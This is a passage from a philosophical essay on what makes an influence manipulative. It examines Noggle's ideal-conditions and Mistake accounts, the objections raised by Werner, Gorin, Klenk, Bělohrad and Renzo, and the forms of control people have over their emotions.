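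He doubts that there is an objective standard for every emotion, and he does not want to delay his definition until someone finds one. Under an objective standard, honest people could also count as manipulators. In the earlier example, a doctor shows her patient a stranger's tumour because the hospital has mixed up its X-rays. The terror she arouses does not fit the facts, but she believes what she is telling him is true and relevant, and it would be odd to call that manipulation.

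The target's own ideals raise a similar problem, because an influencer often doesn't know what they are and so could manipulate someone without any way of finding out. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, further objects that manipulators often exploit people who are already irrationally submissive or prone to guilt. Suppose the son with the lonely mother sincerely believes that a good son never leaves his mother at Christmas and should feel dreadful if he even considers it. When she makes him feel dreadful, she brings him closer to his own ideal. By his own standard she would be innocent of manipulation, although she is exploiting the belief that makes him easy to manipulate.

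Noggle chooses the influencer's ideals, mainly because of a parallel with lying. Someone who tells you something she believes is false, intending you to believe it, is lying even if it turns out to be true. Suppose Desdemona had been having an affair that Iago knew nothing about. Othello's jealousy would have fitted the facts by luck, but Iago still seems to have acted manipulatively, because he would have been trying to make Othello jealous of an affair that Iago believed didn't exist.

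Noggle also thinks that a prohibition on manipulation makes little sense if people can't tell whether they are breaking it. On his account, the influencer can always find out by examining her own intentions.

Other people will find it much harder to tell whether someone acted manipulatively. If Smith makes Jones very angry, an observer has to find out how angry Smith thought Jones should be, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle accepts this and concludes that society would do better to teach people to feel guilty about their own manipulation than to punish it. He adds that we are most likely to know these things about friends and relatives, with whom there are usually better remedies than punishment.

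According to Werner, Kate Manne objected in 2014 that this difficulty is the reverse of the one that led Noggle to reject the target's standard. Influencers would now know whether they were manipulating their targets, but the targets wouldn't. Werner suggests on Noggle's behalf that it may matter more for people to be able to avoid manipulating others than for others to be able to blame them afterwards. That seems reasonable, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether to trust her husband.

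### The sincere racist

The influencer's standard has a consequence that many people find hard to accept. Noggle says that a racist who tries to arouse racial fear in his listeners is not acting manipulatively if he sincerely believes they are in danger, just as an eccentric who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is not lying. We can still condemn the racist for his beliefs, and Noggle thinks he may be worse than a cynic who only pretends to share them. Noggle also says that children who sulk because they honestly think they deserve more attention are not acting manipulatively, and neither is the sincere advertiser whom Gillian Brock put to him as a counterexample.

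Whether a famous example counts as manipulation then depends on what the influencer really thought, which few people can know. In *Manipulation in Politics* (2021), Noggle discusses the Daisy advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, which showed a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion and insinuated that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. People often treat the ad as a paradigm of political manipulation, but Noggle finds it hard to see anything deceptive in its appeal to fear. By the influencer's standard, the ad was not manipulative if its makers really thought that Goldwater was that dangerous and that voters should be that afraid.

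Jason Hanna (2015) argues for an objective standard instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that manipulation, or at least some of it, involves intentionally using non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse, whether or not the influencer thinks they do. Werner cites Hanna's case of a racist candidate for office to support the intuition that arousing racial fear can be manipulative even when it is sincere. Hanna also denies that a manipulator must be culpable, and he would give up the idea that manipulation and lying belong to the same family.

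This view has some plausibility, because voters who have come to fear their neighbours for no good reason may care more about what the candidate did to their thinking than about whether he believed his own speech. And because Hanna requires non-rational means, he need not say that the doctor with the wrong X-ray manipulated her patient, since she offered what she took to be evidence. He would have more trouble with a doctor who honestly overestimates a danger and uses a frightening photograph to get her patient to take it seriously. Werner objects that, on a purely objective standard, one person could manipulate another by moving his feelings in a direction that both of them, after careful reflection, sincerely believe to be ideal.

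Ordinary usage may not settle the matter. According to the Stanford entry, Barnhill suggests that people use "manipulation" inconsistently on this point.

### Egon, Maria and the school principal

The sincere racist does care about his listeners, in a way. Werner changes the example so that the influencer cares only about keeping his target subordinate. A racist school principal speaks to a student from an oppressed group in an elaborately condescending voice. He wants to deepen her insecurity and make her afraid of his own group's power, because he thinks fear is the ideal state for someone in her position. In another version, he also wants to stop her thinking clearly, because he thinks it fitting for her to obey without thinking. If his opinions set the standard for what is ideal, he is only moving her towards her ideal state.

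Werner's Egon is more extreme. He values only the satisfaction of his own desires, and he is convinced that other people's beliefs, desires and emotions are ideal when they serve him. He deceives people and plays on their feelings whenever it is useful, but by his own standard he never leads anyone astray, so he never manipulates anyone. Werner compares him with Maria, an extreme narcissist in an example of Barnhill's. Maria has no opinion about what is ideal for other people, so she can't intend to move them away from it.

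Werner argues that these characters shouldn't be dismissed as clinical cases, because most people's ideas of what is good for others are somewhat self-serving, and Egon's are only an extreme example. The more self-serving an influencer's ideas are, the less often the influencer will count as manipulative under this test, which is the opposite of what one would expect.

Werner also describes the opposite kind of case, in which Noggle's account implies manipulation where there is none. He considers these cases the strongest evidence against Noggle. In one, the principal, out of professional habit, is helpful and informative to the student one day. He still thinks she would be better off uneducated, so by his own standards he is leading her astray. But it would be absurd to say that he manipulates her by teaching her properly.

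### Repairing the standard

Werner thinks these verdicts point to a gap in the account. It requires an influencer to rely on ideals she endorses, but also to judge what is ideal for somebody else. Suppose a doctor would want to feel the full force of the danger if she were ill, while her patient has always valued his peace of mind. She might ask what she would find ideal if she were in his position with her own values, but that ignores who he is. Or she might ask what she would find ideal if she had all his values, but then the ideals are his, and Noggle's account nearly becomes the target-centred one he rejected. Noggle does not say where between these extremes she should stop.

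Werner's proposed repair demands more of the influencer. She must aim at a reasonable reconstruction of what is ideal for the target. This involves being sensitive to how his situation and interests differ from hers, and to disagreements about which attitudes are ideal. She must also bear in mind what each of them may not know and where each is vulnerable. She must be willing to discuss his reasons openly, with the goal of mutual understanding, and leave him room for self-expression and for personal commitments that do not rest on reasoning. Werner offers this only as an incomplete sketch.

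The repair deals well with the principal's good day. He made no such effort in forming his opinion that the student should remain ignorant, so it doesn't count as a view about what is ideal for her, and teaching her doesn't lead her away from any ideal he holds for her. But it isn't clear that the repair counts Egon as a manipulator. If his self-serving opinions don't count either, he has no view about what is ideal for others, which puts him in Maria's position. To call him a manipulator, Werner would have to judge his conduct by the view he would have reached if he had made the effort. That might be a sensible standard, but people could then manipulate others without knowing it, and Noggle chose the influencer's ideals partly to avoid that. The requirements are also too demanding for much of everyday life, since someone who blurts out a warning to a friend has rarely thought about her own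 epistemic limits first.

A distinction that Werner draws may offer a simpler repair. People can disagree about general norms, such as the norm that beliefs should be true or that emotions should suit their objects. They can also agree on those norms but disagree about how to apply them, for instance about whether a particular slight merits anger. Noggle's doubts about objectivity mostly concern application. He could hold the general norms fixed for everyone and let only their application depend on the influencer's opinion.

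Egon would then count as a manipulator whenever he deceives people or plays on feelings he knows to be unfounded. He may think it best for his neighbour to believe a lie, but he knows it is a lie, and the norm for belief is truth, regardless of what suits him. This also preserves the parallel with lying, because Noggle wants every lie to count as manipulation, and Egon's lies would not count if he could choose the norm for belief.

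The principal's case depends on whether an "ideal" emotion is one that fits or one that is useful. Werner often describes the influencer's view as one about what is good for the target, but Noggle's norms for emotion concern fit and salience. If the principal wants the student to be afraid because fear will keep her in her place, and doesn't believe that she is in any danger, he is manipulating her. He is also manipulating her if he uses his voice to stop her from attending to what is relevant. If he believes that she has something to fear, his case is like the sincere racist's. On his good day, he knows that what he teaches her is true, though he regrets teaching it.

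Maria remains a problem for Noggle's account. If she has no view about whether anyone ought to feel guilty, she resembles a person who says whatever is useful without caring whether it is true. That person may not be lying, but few people would think better of him for that. A defender of Noggle could add a clause about indifference, or say that Maria isn't manipulating anyone but is doing something just as bad. Adding the clause seems more natural, since people would call her manipulative without hesitation.

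The sincere racist is also not guilty of manipulation, though he is still to blame for other wrongs. This is easier to accept if we distinguish what he did from what happened to his listeners. They have fears that do not fit, much as people who trust an honest flat-earther have false beliefs although nobody lied to them. In 2018 Noggle proposed a similar distinction. He suggested that we should use a person's own ideals to decide whether that person is guilty of acting manipulatively, but that objective criteria may be better for questions of public policy, such as whether health workers should use certain nudges. Werner objects that nothing would connect these two uses of the word. But if the general norms stay fixed, they connect the two uses, because a regulator and a friend can both ask whether an appeal moves people's emotions away from what fits, although only the friend also needs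 to know what the speaker believed.

### Bad reasons and borrowed feelings

Claudia Mills's (1995) account also relies on what the influencer thinks. She says that a manipulator offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound", knowing that they are faulty (quoted in the Stanford entry). The doctor who says "a year" fits this description. Noggle considers the two accounts parallel, or nearly so, for changes in belief. He objects that some manipulators offer no reasons at all. Hansel sulks instead of arguing that his wish for Chinese food should prevail, and this is frustrating partly because he has stopped giving reasons. Barnhill makes a similar objection, using the example of a seller who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell will make buyers more inclined to make an offer.

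Mills could answer part of this with Dow's idea that an emotion can serve as a premise. If Mike makes Janice feel guilty about her holiday, her undeserved guilt may become a bad reason for cancelling that feels to her like a good one. Guilt trips would then fit Mills's definition, but the cookies still would not, since their smell gives the buyers no premise about the house.

The political theorist Keith Dowding sets out ideal conditions for persuasion in a deliberative democracy rather than defining manipulation directly. Under these conditions, persuaders should not appeal to reasons they do not accept or emotions they do not share. This rule has the practical advantage that a speaker can usually tell whether she is indignant more easily than she can judge how indignant her audience should be. It also rules out the politician who stirs up hatred of foreigners while privately finding that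 hatred ridiculous.

Sharing the emotion, though, is neither necessary nor sufficient for an appeal to be non-manipulative. A doctor who has given the same warning a thousand times may be calm, and her own life isn't at risk, but she does nothing wrong if she frightens a patient who ought to be frightened. A father who smokes with his daughter in the car may have reason to feel guilty, and his doctor can say so without feeling guilty herself. On the other hand, suppose a man with a phobia of flying wants to go on holiday by train. He knows that flying is safe, but he frightens his wife until she is as scared as he is. He shares her fear and is still manipulating her. The condition works better if "share" means something like "regard as appropriate for the target". It then comes close to Noggle's account, and the sincere racist satisfies it too.

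### From faulty emotions to mistakes

Noggle has since widened his account. In *Manipulation* (2025), he defends what he calls the Mistake Account, and he returns to it in a forthcoming paper, *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026). According to the 2026 revision of his Stanford entry, the account defines manipulation as influence that works by getting the target to make a mistake. Having a false belief or an unfitting emotion is one kind of mistake, so the account still covers the attempts to lead people astray that he described in 1996.

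Noggle widened his account to cover pressure. He concedes in the entry that nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't clearly give the target a faulty mental state. In 1996, he had explained Hansel's sulk as an attempt to distort Gretel's sympathy. But Gretel might see that Hansel's preference deserves no extra weight tonight and give in only to stop the sulking. On the Mistake Account, her mistake is then akrasia, because the pressure works by getting her to do what she judges she should not do.

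Noggle has not clearly settled whose standard decides what counts as a mistake. The revised entry describes the influencer's standard, which it attributes to his 1996 paper, and the objective one, but does not endorse either. Werner considers the Mistake Account apparently neutral, but he notes that Noggle describes it as an extension of the earlier view rather than a revision, which may mean that Noggle still favours the influencer's ideals.

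The claim about akrasia is also open to doubt. The Stanford entry leaves open whether the claim will convince people and cites criticism by Shlomo Cohen. One reason for doubt is that giving in to pressure can be sensible. A parent whose child has nagged for twenty minutes may decide that some peace is worth the price of an ice cream. She acts on her own judgment and makes no obvious mistake, yet nagging is a standard example of manipulation.

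The angry doctor presents the opposite difficulty. If her patient already thinks that he should stop smoking, he was akratic while he smoked, acting against his own judgment. Her anger gets him to do what he judges best, so his choice to stop is not an akratic mistake. If she is manipulating him, it must be because her anger distorts what he feels or attends to, which is how Noggle explained such cases in 1996.

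## Whether manipulation can leave a person in an ideal state

The angry doctor gets her patient to do what he already thinks he should do, and it is hard to find anything wrong with the state she leaves him in. Several philosophers think nothing has to be wrong with it, since one person can manipulate another whose beliefs are true, whose emotions are fitting and who is doing what he has most reason to do. If they are right, the ideal-conditions test fails no matter whose ideals it uses.

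### Good reasons, chosen because they work

Mills says that manipulators disguise bad reasons as good ones, and also that they judge a reason by whether it works. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, points out that these claims can conflict, because someone who cares only about what works will offer a good reason whenever it works better than a bad one.

In one of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time. He doubts you will believe it, so he spends the two months earning your trust. He gives you sensible advice, argues soundly, makes true claims you can easily check, and criticises other people for lying. Then he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Thanks to him, you have formed true beliefs and made good choices. Gorin adds that you had no reason to distrust him, since he was never going to tell the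 lie. But if you found his journal a year later and read about the plan, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you.

In another case, a candidate called Green runs for president only to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She would lose if she centred her campaign on this, so she asks polling experts what voters care about, adopts the most popular position on every other issue, argues persuasively for those positions and wins. She then pursues her emissions policies aggressively, although most of her voters oppose them. Gorin allows that the popular policies may also have been the right ones. If so, her supporters had good reasons to vote for her and acted on them, but he still thinks she acted manipulatively.

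Neither case depends on emotion, but Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes one that does. A politician makes sexist remarks to enrage his opponents. They protest, and he gains because his supporters and some undecided voters dislike the protest. Anger is a reasonable response to sexist remarks, so he doesn't seem to be making anyone's anger less fitting.

Similarly, suppose a clinic pays the doctor for every patient who enrols in its stop-smoking course. She gives her patient the true figures in a grave voice. He believes them, becomes as frightened as he ought to be, and makes a good decision by enrolling. But she has never checked the figures, and she would have used false ones if that would have enrolled more patients. He would still have grounds for complaint if he learned how she had chosen her words.

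Gorin later defined manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, which explains the complaint. The doctor would have given the same warning whether or not her patient had anything to fear. So on this definition she is manipulating him, even if the warning happens to leave him with accurate beliefs and a fitting emotion.

### Intentions the target does not know about

Bělohrad (2019) defends Noggle, arguing in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation* that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. If so, Gorin's targets do end up with a faulty belief about the influencer. You thought the man with the journal valued honesty, Green's supporters thought she argued for her policies because she believed in them, and the patient thought his doctor was worried about him.

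Klenk objects that this reply is nearly circular. If the norm that Green's supporters violate is that people should not act on disingenuous influences, then manipulation is an attempt to make someone violate a norm against being manipulated. But Bělohrad doesn't seem to need such a norm. If Green's supporters have a false belief about why she is arguing for a policy, they violate the ordinary norm that beliefs should be true, which is already on Noggle's list. Green also intends them to have this false belief, because her plan depends on it.

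Green could instead drop the pretence and say at every rally that she cares only about emissions, that she took the rest of her platform from the polls, and that she will carry it out because she has promised to. Her reasons for choosing the platform would be the same, but it would be hard to accuse her of manipulating anyone. This suggests that the concealment mattered. The paid doctor's case is similar, though telling her patient about the fee might not be enough. He would also have to know that she hadn't checked the figures.

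The case of the politician who provokes his opponents needs a different reply, since they may know what he is doing. Noggle can appeal to the norm about salience. The opponents should be angry, but they should also be thinking about how their protest will look to undecided voters, and the politician is counting on their anger to put that out of their minds. If they have thought about it and decided to protest anyway, it is much less clear that he has manipulated them, since he may just have predicted what they would do.

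If false beliefs about the influencer count as departures from the ideal state, then cases in which an influencer with bad motives gives good reasons don't refute the ideal-conditions test. But people often hide their motives out of politeness, and a doctor who finds a patient tiresome but acts pleased to see him would then be manipulating him, if only slightly. Bělohrad requires that the influencer deliberately project an intention she doesn't have, so it isn't enough that an observer can imagine an ulterior motive. He thinks that showing she did so is about as hard as showing that someone lied.

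Bělohrad's stronger claim, that all manipulation involves concealed intentions, is harder to accept. In an example from Dunstan's *Manipulation and Influence* (2023), Megan thinks her boyfriend Darcy has been neglecting her, so she flirts with a shop assistant in front of him and winks at Darcy as she does it. She has concealed nothing, and Darcy knows she is only trying to make him jealous, but he feels jealous anyway. The ideal-conditions test counts this as manipulation without Bělohrad's addition, because Megan is trying to arouse jealousy that she knows is unfounded.

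### Pressure that gives a real reason

Pressure is a harder case because it may not move a person away from an ideal state. In Klenk's example of emotional blackmail, Mark is a terrible cook who takes rejection badly. At lunch he tells his wife, Carola, that he will hurt himself unless she eats the food he has made. If he means it, she is right to believe him, her fear for him is fitting, and she has a real reason to eat. She may even give that reason exactly the weight it deserves.

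Noggle later replied that pressure works through weakness of will. That doesn't apply if Carola decides that keeping Mark safe is worth a bad lunch, because she is then acting on her best judgment.

Some pressure does involve faulty attitudes. If Mark is bluffing, he is trying to give Carola a false belief. If he tells her that it will be her fault, he is trying to make her feel guilt she wouldn't deserve. A lot of peer pressure resembles this. Another of Dunstan's characters, Percy, keeps buying drinks for his friend Sarah, who is trying to drink less, and accuses her of ingratitude when she refuses them. Refusing a drink she didn't ask for isn't ungrateful, so the guilt he is trying to arouse doesn't fit. Klenk's example of peer pressure is less persuasive. Taylor hates drinking but feels he has to join in to keep his cheap room in a fraternity house. It isn't clear that anyone is trying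 to make him drink, so there may be no manipulator.

Charm is similar. Suppose a patient likes a nurse, and she uses this to get him to join a drug trial. He may be right to like her, but his liking has very little to do with whether he should join. If she means it to decide the question, she is trying to make him give it too much weight, though few people would object if she only wanted to make his visits more pleasant.

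In the remaining counterexamples, the pressure is open, refusing would have real drawbacks, and the target weighs those drawbacks correctly. Carola's case is one, although Mark's threat is so serious that some people would call it coercion. The child who nags his parent for an ice cream is a milder case, since the parent could easily refuse.

The ideal-conditions test misses this kind of manipulation because it compares the target's emotion with his situation, and a person who applies pressure changes the situation. A doctor who falsely tells her patient that he has a year to live creates fear without creating any danger. Rick Ross, the Winnipeg doctor, made the danger real, so his patients' fear fitted their situation.

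Mills avoids the problem by applying the word "manipulation" only to certain influences on the target's mind, not to changes in his options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this distinction matters so much. A man who threatens to end a friendship changes his friend's options, but he seems to interfere with her mind at least as directly as Iago does when he leaves a handkerchief for Othello to misinterpret.

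### A fear removed by a trick

Gorin also complains that Noggle overlooks paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator wants the target to do something she believes he has good reason to do. Stated that broadly, the complaint doesn't count against Noggle's account, because his norms apply to beliefs, desires and emotions, not to what people do as a result. The doctor who says "a year" wants her patient to do the right thing, but she tries to bring this about by giving him a belief she knows is false.

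The same goes for many tricks that calm people down. Suppose a doctor gives a sugar pill to a man who is terrified of flying and tells him it is a powerful sedative. His fear improves, falling to the level that flying merits, but he now has a false belief about the pill. Noggle's definition requires only one attitude to fall further short of the ideal, so the doctor's trick counts as manipulation.

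A counterexample to Noggle needs a trick that improves the target's emotion without making anything else worse. Gorin's example uses the framing effect, people's tendency to respond differently to the same information when its wording changes. A severely depressed patient struggles to make a decision that fits her own considered judgments, so her doctor words the options in a way that leads her to make it.

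A similar case involves fear. A man needs an operation that nine out of ten patients survive. He knows the odds and thinks he should have the operation, but whenever he thinks about the one in ten who die, he feels a terror out of proportion to the risk. His surgeon talks only about the nine in ten who survive, because she knows that this wording soothes people. His terror shrinks to a reasonable fear, and he signs the form. Everything she told him was true, and he already knew it.

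On Noggle's account this is non-rational counselling. Gorin would presumably call it manipulation, as he does in the case of the depressed patient. He doesn't think that patient's doctor does anything wrong, even pro tanto, because the patient isn't responding well to reasons and has good reason, from her own point of view, to make the decision. He suspects that people who won't call it manipulation are assuming that manipulation is always wrong.

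He may be right about some of them, but there is another reason to hesitate. In his example of a doctor who plainly does use framing to manipulate, Ms Jackson, a ninety-year-old patient, insists on an expensive treatment that Dr Rasmussin thinks would be futile for her and that other people need more. Instead of telling her that 90 per cent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that 10 per cent don't, and she decides that it is too dangerous, though danger is not why he objects to it. He uses the wording to make her more afraid than he thinks the risk merits, whereas the surgeon uses it to bring a patient's fear down to what the risk merits. If framing is like a grave tone of voice, which can frighten someone too much or just enough, then using the same technique need not make both doctors manipulators.

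It also matters whether the surgeon's wording calms the man so that he can act on reasons he already accepted, or leads him to sign because "ninety survive" sounds good, which is irrelevant. Klenk discusses the second possibility using a school cafeteria manager who places healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. The pupils may choose on poor grounds, but Klenk says that the manager intends only that they eat better, and that their poor grounds are a side effect. That seems wrong if the manager knows why the arrangement works. He is then relying on the pupils to give too much weight to what they see first, and people normally intend the means they choose. Noggle can therefore say that the manager is manipulating the pupils, and that the surgeon is manipulating her patient if she is relying on the same sort of mistake. If she isn't, it is doubtful that she is manipulating him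 at all. Either way, correction by trickery doesn't provide a clear counterexample.

### Not caring whether the target sees the reasons

Klenk thinks philosophers have paid too much attention to what manipulators intend and too little to what they fail to do. On his account, a manipulator doesn't choose her method for its ability to reveal reasons to the target. He has called this negligence and carelessness, but he now calls his account the indifference view. He explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

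He tests for this by asking whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if hers had not revealed reasons to the target. An honest doctor would stop using her figures if she learned that they were misleading, but the doctor who is paid for enrolments would keep using them as long as they still filled places.

A method reveals reasons if it makes the target more likely to do, think or feel what his reasons support, because he recognises those reasons. For Klenk, pictures and displays of emotion can do this, just as arguments can. So the doctor can show her patient the diseased lung without manipulating him if she chose the photograph to help him grasp the danger. She doesn't have to be concerned for his welfare either. A marketer who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a medicine isn't manipulating the people who read it, even if he doesn't care what happens to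 them. Klenk uses this example against a rival proposal, close to Gorin's, on which a manipulator is someone who doesn't care whether the change she produces is reasonable for the target.

On the indifference view, Maria, the narcissist who didn't fit Noggle's definition, is a manipulator simply because she has no interest in other people's reasons. Dunstan makes a more modest change, extending Noggle's account to cover what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. This would cover Maria when she says whatever is useful. It also preserves the difference between her and Iago, who cares a great deal about the truth because he needs Othello not to find it.

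Klenk's account also covers much harmless behaviour. A man who tells a joke to cheer up a grieving friend probably isn't trying to reveal any reasons to her. Klenk accepts that lovers, parents and bantering friends often manipulate each other, and he thinks context determines whether they do anything wrong. His use of "manipulation" is therefore nearly as neutral as Fischer and Illies's.

A more serious problem concerns pressure, which the account was supposed to explain. Mark's threat works only because it gives Carola a reason to eat. If it had given her no reason, he would have tried something else. By Klenk's test, then, he isn't manipulating her. Klenk would answer that Mark is interested in reasons only as a means, whereas someone who persuades wants the other person to see the reasons for their own sake. But an armed robber, too, is interested in reasons only as a means of getting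 his victim to comply. Klenk recognises that coercers don't value reasonable change for itself, so this answer doesn't separate manipulation from coercion.

Klenk adds the condition that the method must in fact reveal reasons. He is thinking of someone like Mr Spock, whom you can influence only with written proofs. Every method open to you would reveal reasons to him, yet it seems you could still use a proof to manipulate him. The added condition doesn't help with this case, because a proof meets it. It also has the unwelcome result that the doctor whose hospital mixed up its X-rays counts as manipulating her patient, because the stranger's tumour reveals nothing about his health. Yet she cares very much about showing him the truth. The account is more plausible without this condition.

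### The right thing for the wrong reason

Massimo Renzo's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, comes closer to explaining the angry doctor. Renzo says that manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons, so that those people fall short. They can fall short by failing to do what they have reason to do, or by doing the right thing for the wrong reason.

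The angry doctor's patient is right to stop smoking, and he himself thinks he should, but he stops because the doctor will be unpleasant if he doesn't. The patient who believes that he has a year to live also stops because of something other than his actual condition. The doctor gets the result she wants by using her patient's effort to work out what to do about his lungs. Renzo's account can therefore explain why a person might feel aggrieved at someone who got him to do exactly what he ought to have done.

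Renzo thinks this explains what is wrong with manipulation. The manipulator needs her target's ability to deliberate and act, so she leaves it working and uses it for her own ends. He says the same of paternalistic manipulation. A friend who manipulates you into keeping your own resolution wants you to succeed, but she still imposes that end on you when you should be free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

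What counts as a wrong reason is less clear. Suppose a factory offers a bonus to workers who give up smoking, and some quit for the money. The employer hasn't manipulated them. Money is a good reason to act, but so is avoiding a scene with one's doctor. If the patient falls short of the ideal when he acts on his doctor's anger, there must be a relevant difference between her anger and the bonus. The encyclopedia raises the general problem that there are many kinds of reasons, including moral, prudential, objective and subjective ones, and these accounts need to say which ones matter.

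Perhaps the difference is that the workers have no claim to the bonus, whereas a patient is entitled to reasonable patience from his doctor whether he smokes or not. She is attaching a condition to something she already owes him. Patricia Greenspan similarly suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship, which differ between, say, friends and business partners. But if we use this idea to define manipulation, we have to know what people owe each other before we can say who is manipulating whom. That brings back much of the moralised usage that Wood opposed.

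### Two routes to manipulation

Another response is a disjunctive account, which gives up on a single explanation and says that an influence is manipulative if it involves either trickery or pressure. Rudinow gave an early version, which covers deception and playing on a supposed weakness, and several philosophers have followed him. Noggle's original norms could then explain trickery, while open nagging and sincere emotional blackmail would count as manipulation even if they left no attitude in a worse state.

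This is less arbitrary than it sounds when applied to emotional appeals. Someone who wants to use another person's fear can make her fear something that isn't dangerous, or he can create a real danger. The lying doctor does the first and the angry doctor does the second. Similarly, Mike can make Janice feel guilty about an innocent holiday, or he can wait until she has promised to stay at home and then ask her to choose between breaking the promise and giving up the trip. Any guilt she feels about breaking her promise may be fitting, but Mike has arranged for her to face it.

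One objection to this two-part definition is that it doesn't explain why people use one word for both parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that we should look for something the two kinds of manipulation share before concluding, reluctantly, that they are irreducibly different. Klenk adds that nobody has given a satisfactory analysis of pressure, so the second half of the definition is little more than a label.

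Attempts to find a common element have not been very successful. Greenspan suggests that manipulation involves elements of both coercion and deception. Manipulators do often combine the two, for instance when they exaggerate how much a person's friends will disapprove of her. But if manipulation always required both, it would exclude the child who nags openly. It would also exclude one of Greenspan's own examples, in which Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him to let them do it. She describes this as what might be considered benign manipulation, though Tom doesn't pressure his friends.

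Marcia Baron instead looks for the common element in the manipulator's character, treating manipulativeness as a vice of trying too hard, or in the wrong ways, to influence what other people do. This covers both Tom and the nagging child, but it also covers people who aren't manipulative. Someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a colleague who has asked him to stop is trying too hard to influence her, but he is only being a nuisance. Ackerman and Cohen conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will work, because manipulation has many features, none of which is present in every case.

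Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that if manipulative acts have no condition in common, no single moral reason can count against all of them. For emotional appeals, this seems acceptable. The patient whose doctor lied to him can complain that she gave him a fear he had no reason to feel. The patient whose doctor was angry can't say that, but he can complain that she made an honest decision about his health harder than it needed to be.

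A disjunctive account still needs a criterion for which pressure is manipulative, since shops, employers and tax offices make some choices more costly every day without manipulating anyone. Rudinow requires the manipulator to play on a weakness that he believes is irresistible. This excludes most prices and fines, but it also excludes a nagging child who knows that his parent could easily say no.

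## What makes an emotion controlled or uncontrolled

Rudinow's condition depends on what a target can resist, or at least on what the manipulator thinks he can resist. A parent can refuse to buy an ice cream, while a man gasping for breath perhaps can't refuse the form his doctor puts in front of him. But "can't" is ambiguous here, because the man might be unable to stop being afraid or unable to keep his fear from determining what he does. He could lack one of these abilities and have the other, so a test based on control has to specify which kind.

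### Five kinds of control

Someone who says that a person controls an emotion might mean any of the following:

- She chooses whether the emotion arises, as she might choose to raise her arm.
- She can moderate it once it has arisen, for instance by breathing slowly until her terror becomes unease.
- It changes when she learns that it is mistaken. Silva (2022), in *Emotions and their Reasons*, gives the example of a friend who stood you up because of a family emergency, which is a reason not to be angry with him. Your anger is under this kind of control if it fades when you find out.
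- She decides whether to act on it. A furious employee may go home without sending the email she has written.
- She chooses the situations that provoke it. A man who is afraid of dogs can walk to work along a road where nobody keeps one.

A person can have some of these kinds of control over an emotion and lack others. Suppose Ingrid has been afraid of flying for twenty years. She never chose to be afraid and can't choose to stop. She knows how safe flying is and can recite the figures, but this makes no difference to her fear. If she counts her breaths, her panic subsides to a level she can bear. Her job takes her abroad every month, so she can't avoid aeroplanes unless she finds other work. Her fear is involuntary and unreasonable, but she still gets on the plane every month.

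The opposite combination is just as familiar. A man whose friend fails to turn up sends him a vicious message, then hears about the emergency that kept him away and stops being angry at once. His anger responded to the facts, but he had very little control over what he did while angry.

### Whether anyone can deliberate her way to an emotion

Some philosophers think that we lack an important kind of control over all our emotions, including the ones that cause no trouble. *Deliberative Control and Eliminativism about Reasons for Emotions* defends the view that there are no reasons for emotions. "Reason" here means a consideration that counts in favour of an attitude, which may differ from whatever caused it. The argument has two premises:

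1. A fact is a reason for someone to have an attitude only if she can deliberate to that attitude at least partly on the basis of that fact.
2. Nobody can deliberate to an emotion.
3. Therefore, there are no reasons for emotions.

The case for the first premise starts from the fact that people have reasons for their beliefs and intentions, but not for headaches or indigestion. Eliminativists explain this by saying that we control our beliefs and intentions in a way that we don't control headaches. We can consider whether something is true and come to believe it by answering that question. Eliminativists call this deliberative control. It differs from the control we have over our arms, because nobody can decide at will to believe that the number of stars is even.

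The second premise relies on a strict idea of deliberation. To deliberate is to try to settle a question, and to settle it is to form an attitude. For example, when someone settles whether the shop is open, she comes to believe that it is or that it isn't, and when she settles whether to go, she forms an intention to go or to stay at home. So if people could arrive at emotions by deliberating, there would have to be a question that someone settles by becoming afraid or by ceasing to be afraid.

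Suppose a speaker dreads tomorrow's conference talk. He can ask whether it will go badly, whether having to give it is bad, and whether he should be afraid. His answers to these questions are beliefs, and forming them may not change his fear. He may conclude that the talk will go well and that he has nothing to fear, and still be afraid. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists despite a contrary judgment, as his fear would here. The reverse also happens, as when someone judges that she should be sad about her grandmother's death and feels nothing.

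An opponent might reply that whether to be afraid is a further question, which the speaker hasn't settled until his fear has gone. The opponent could compare him to a weak-willed person who is convinced that she should give to charity but doesn't form the intention to. Nobody concludes from such cases that people can't form intentions by deliberating.

Eliminativists answer that the two cases differ in what the person wants. The woman who doesn't give to charity doesn't want to give, or wants something else more. If her desires changed, she would form the intention to give, so in a good sense she is able to form it. The speaker already wants to stop being afraid but is still afraid, so he seems to lack this kind of ability to stop.

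Eliminativists extend this conclusion to emotions that change easily. If the speaker's fear had vanished as soon as he judged that the talk would go well, his judgment would have caused the change, but the change would not have been part of what he decided. A person who decides to take an aspirin may get rid of her headache, but she doesn't end it by deliberation alone. In the same way, eliminativists say, we deliberate about our emotions and hope that they will change to match our conclusions.

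Eliminativists still accept that emotions follow our judgments without difficulty in many ordinary cases, and that emotions can be fitting or unfitting. On their view, a man whose partner is plainly trustworthy may have no reasons against his jealousy, but the jealousy is still unfitting, and he acts wrongly if he becomes possessive. The ideal-conditions test depends on fit, so it could still hold. Eliminativism is a bigger problem for Dow's account of persuasion. He thinks that listeners can infer an emotion from what a speaker tells them, whereas an eliminativist would say that they infer only beliefs and that the emotion follows as an effect.

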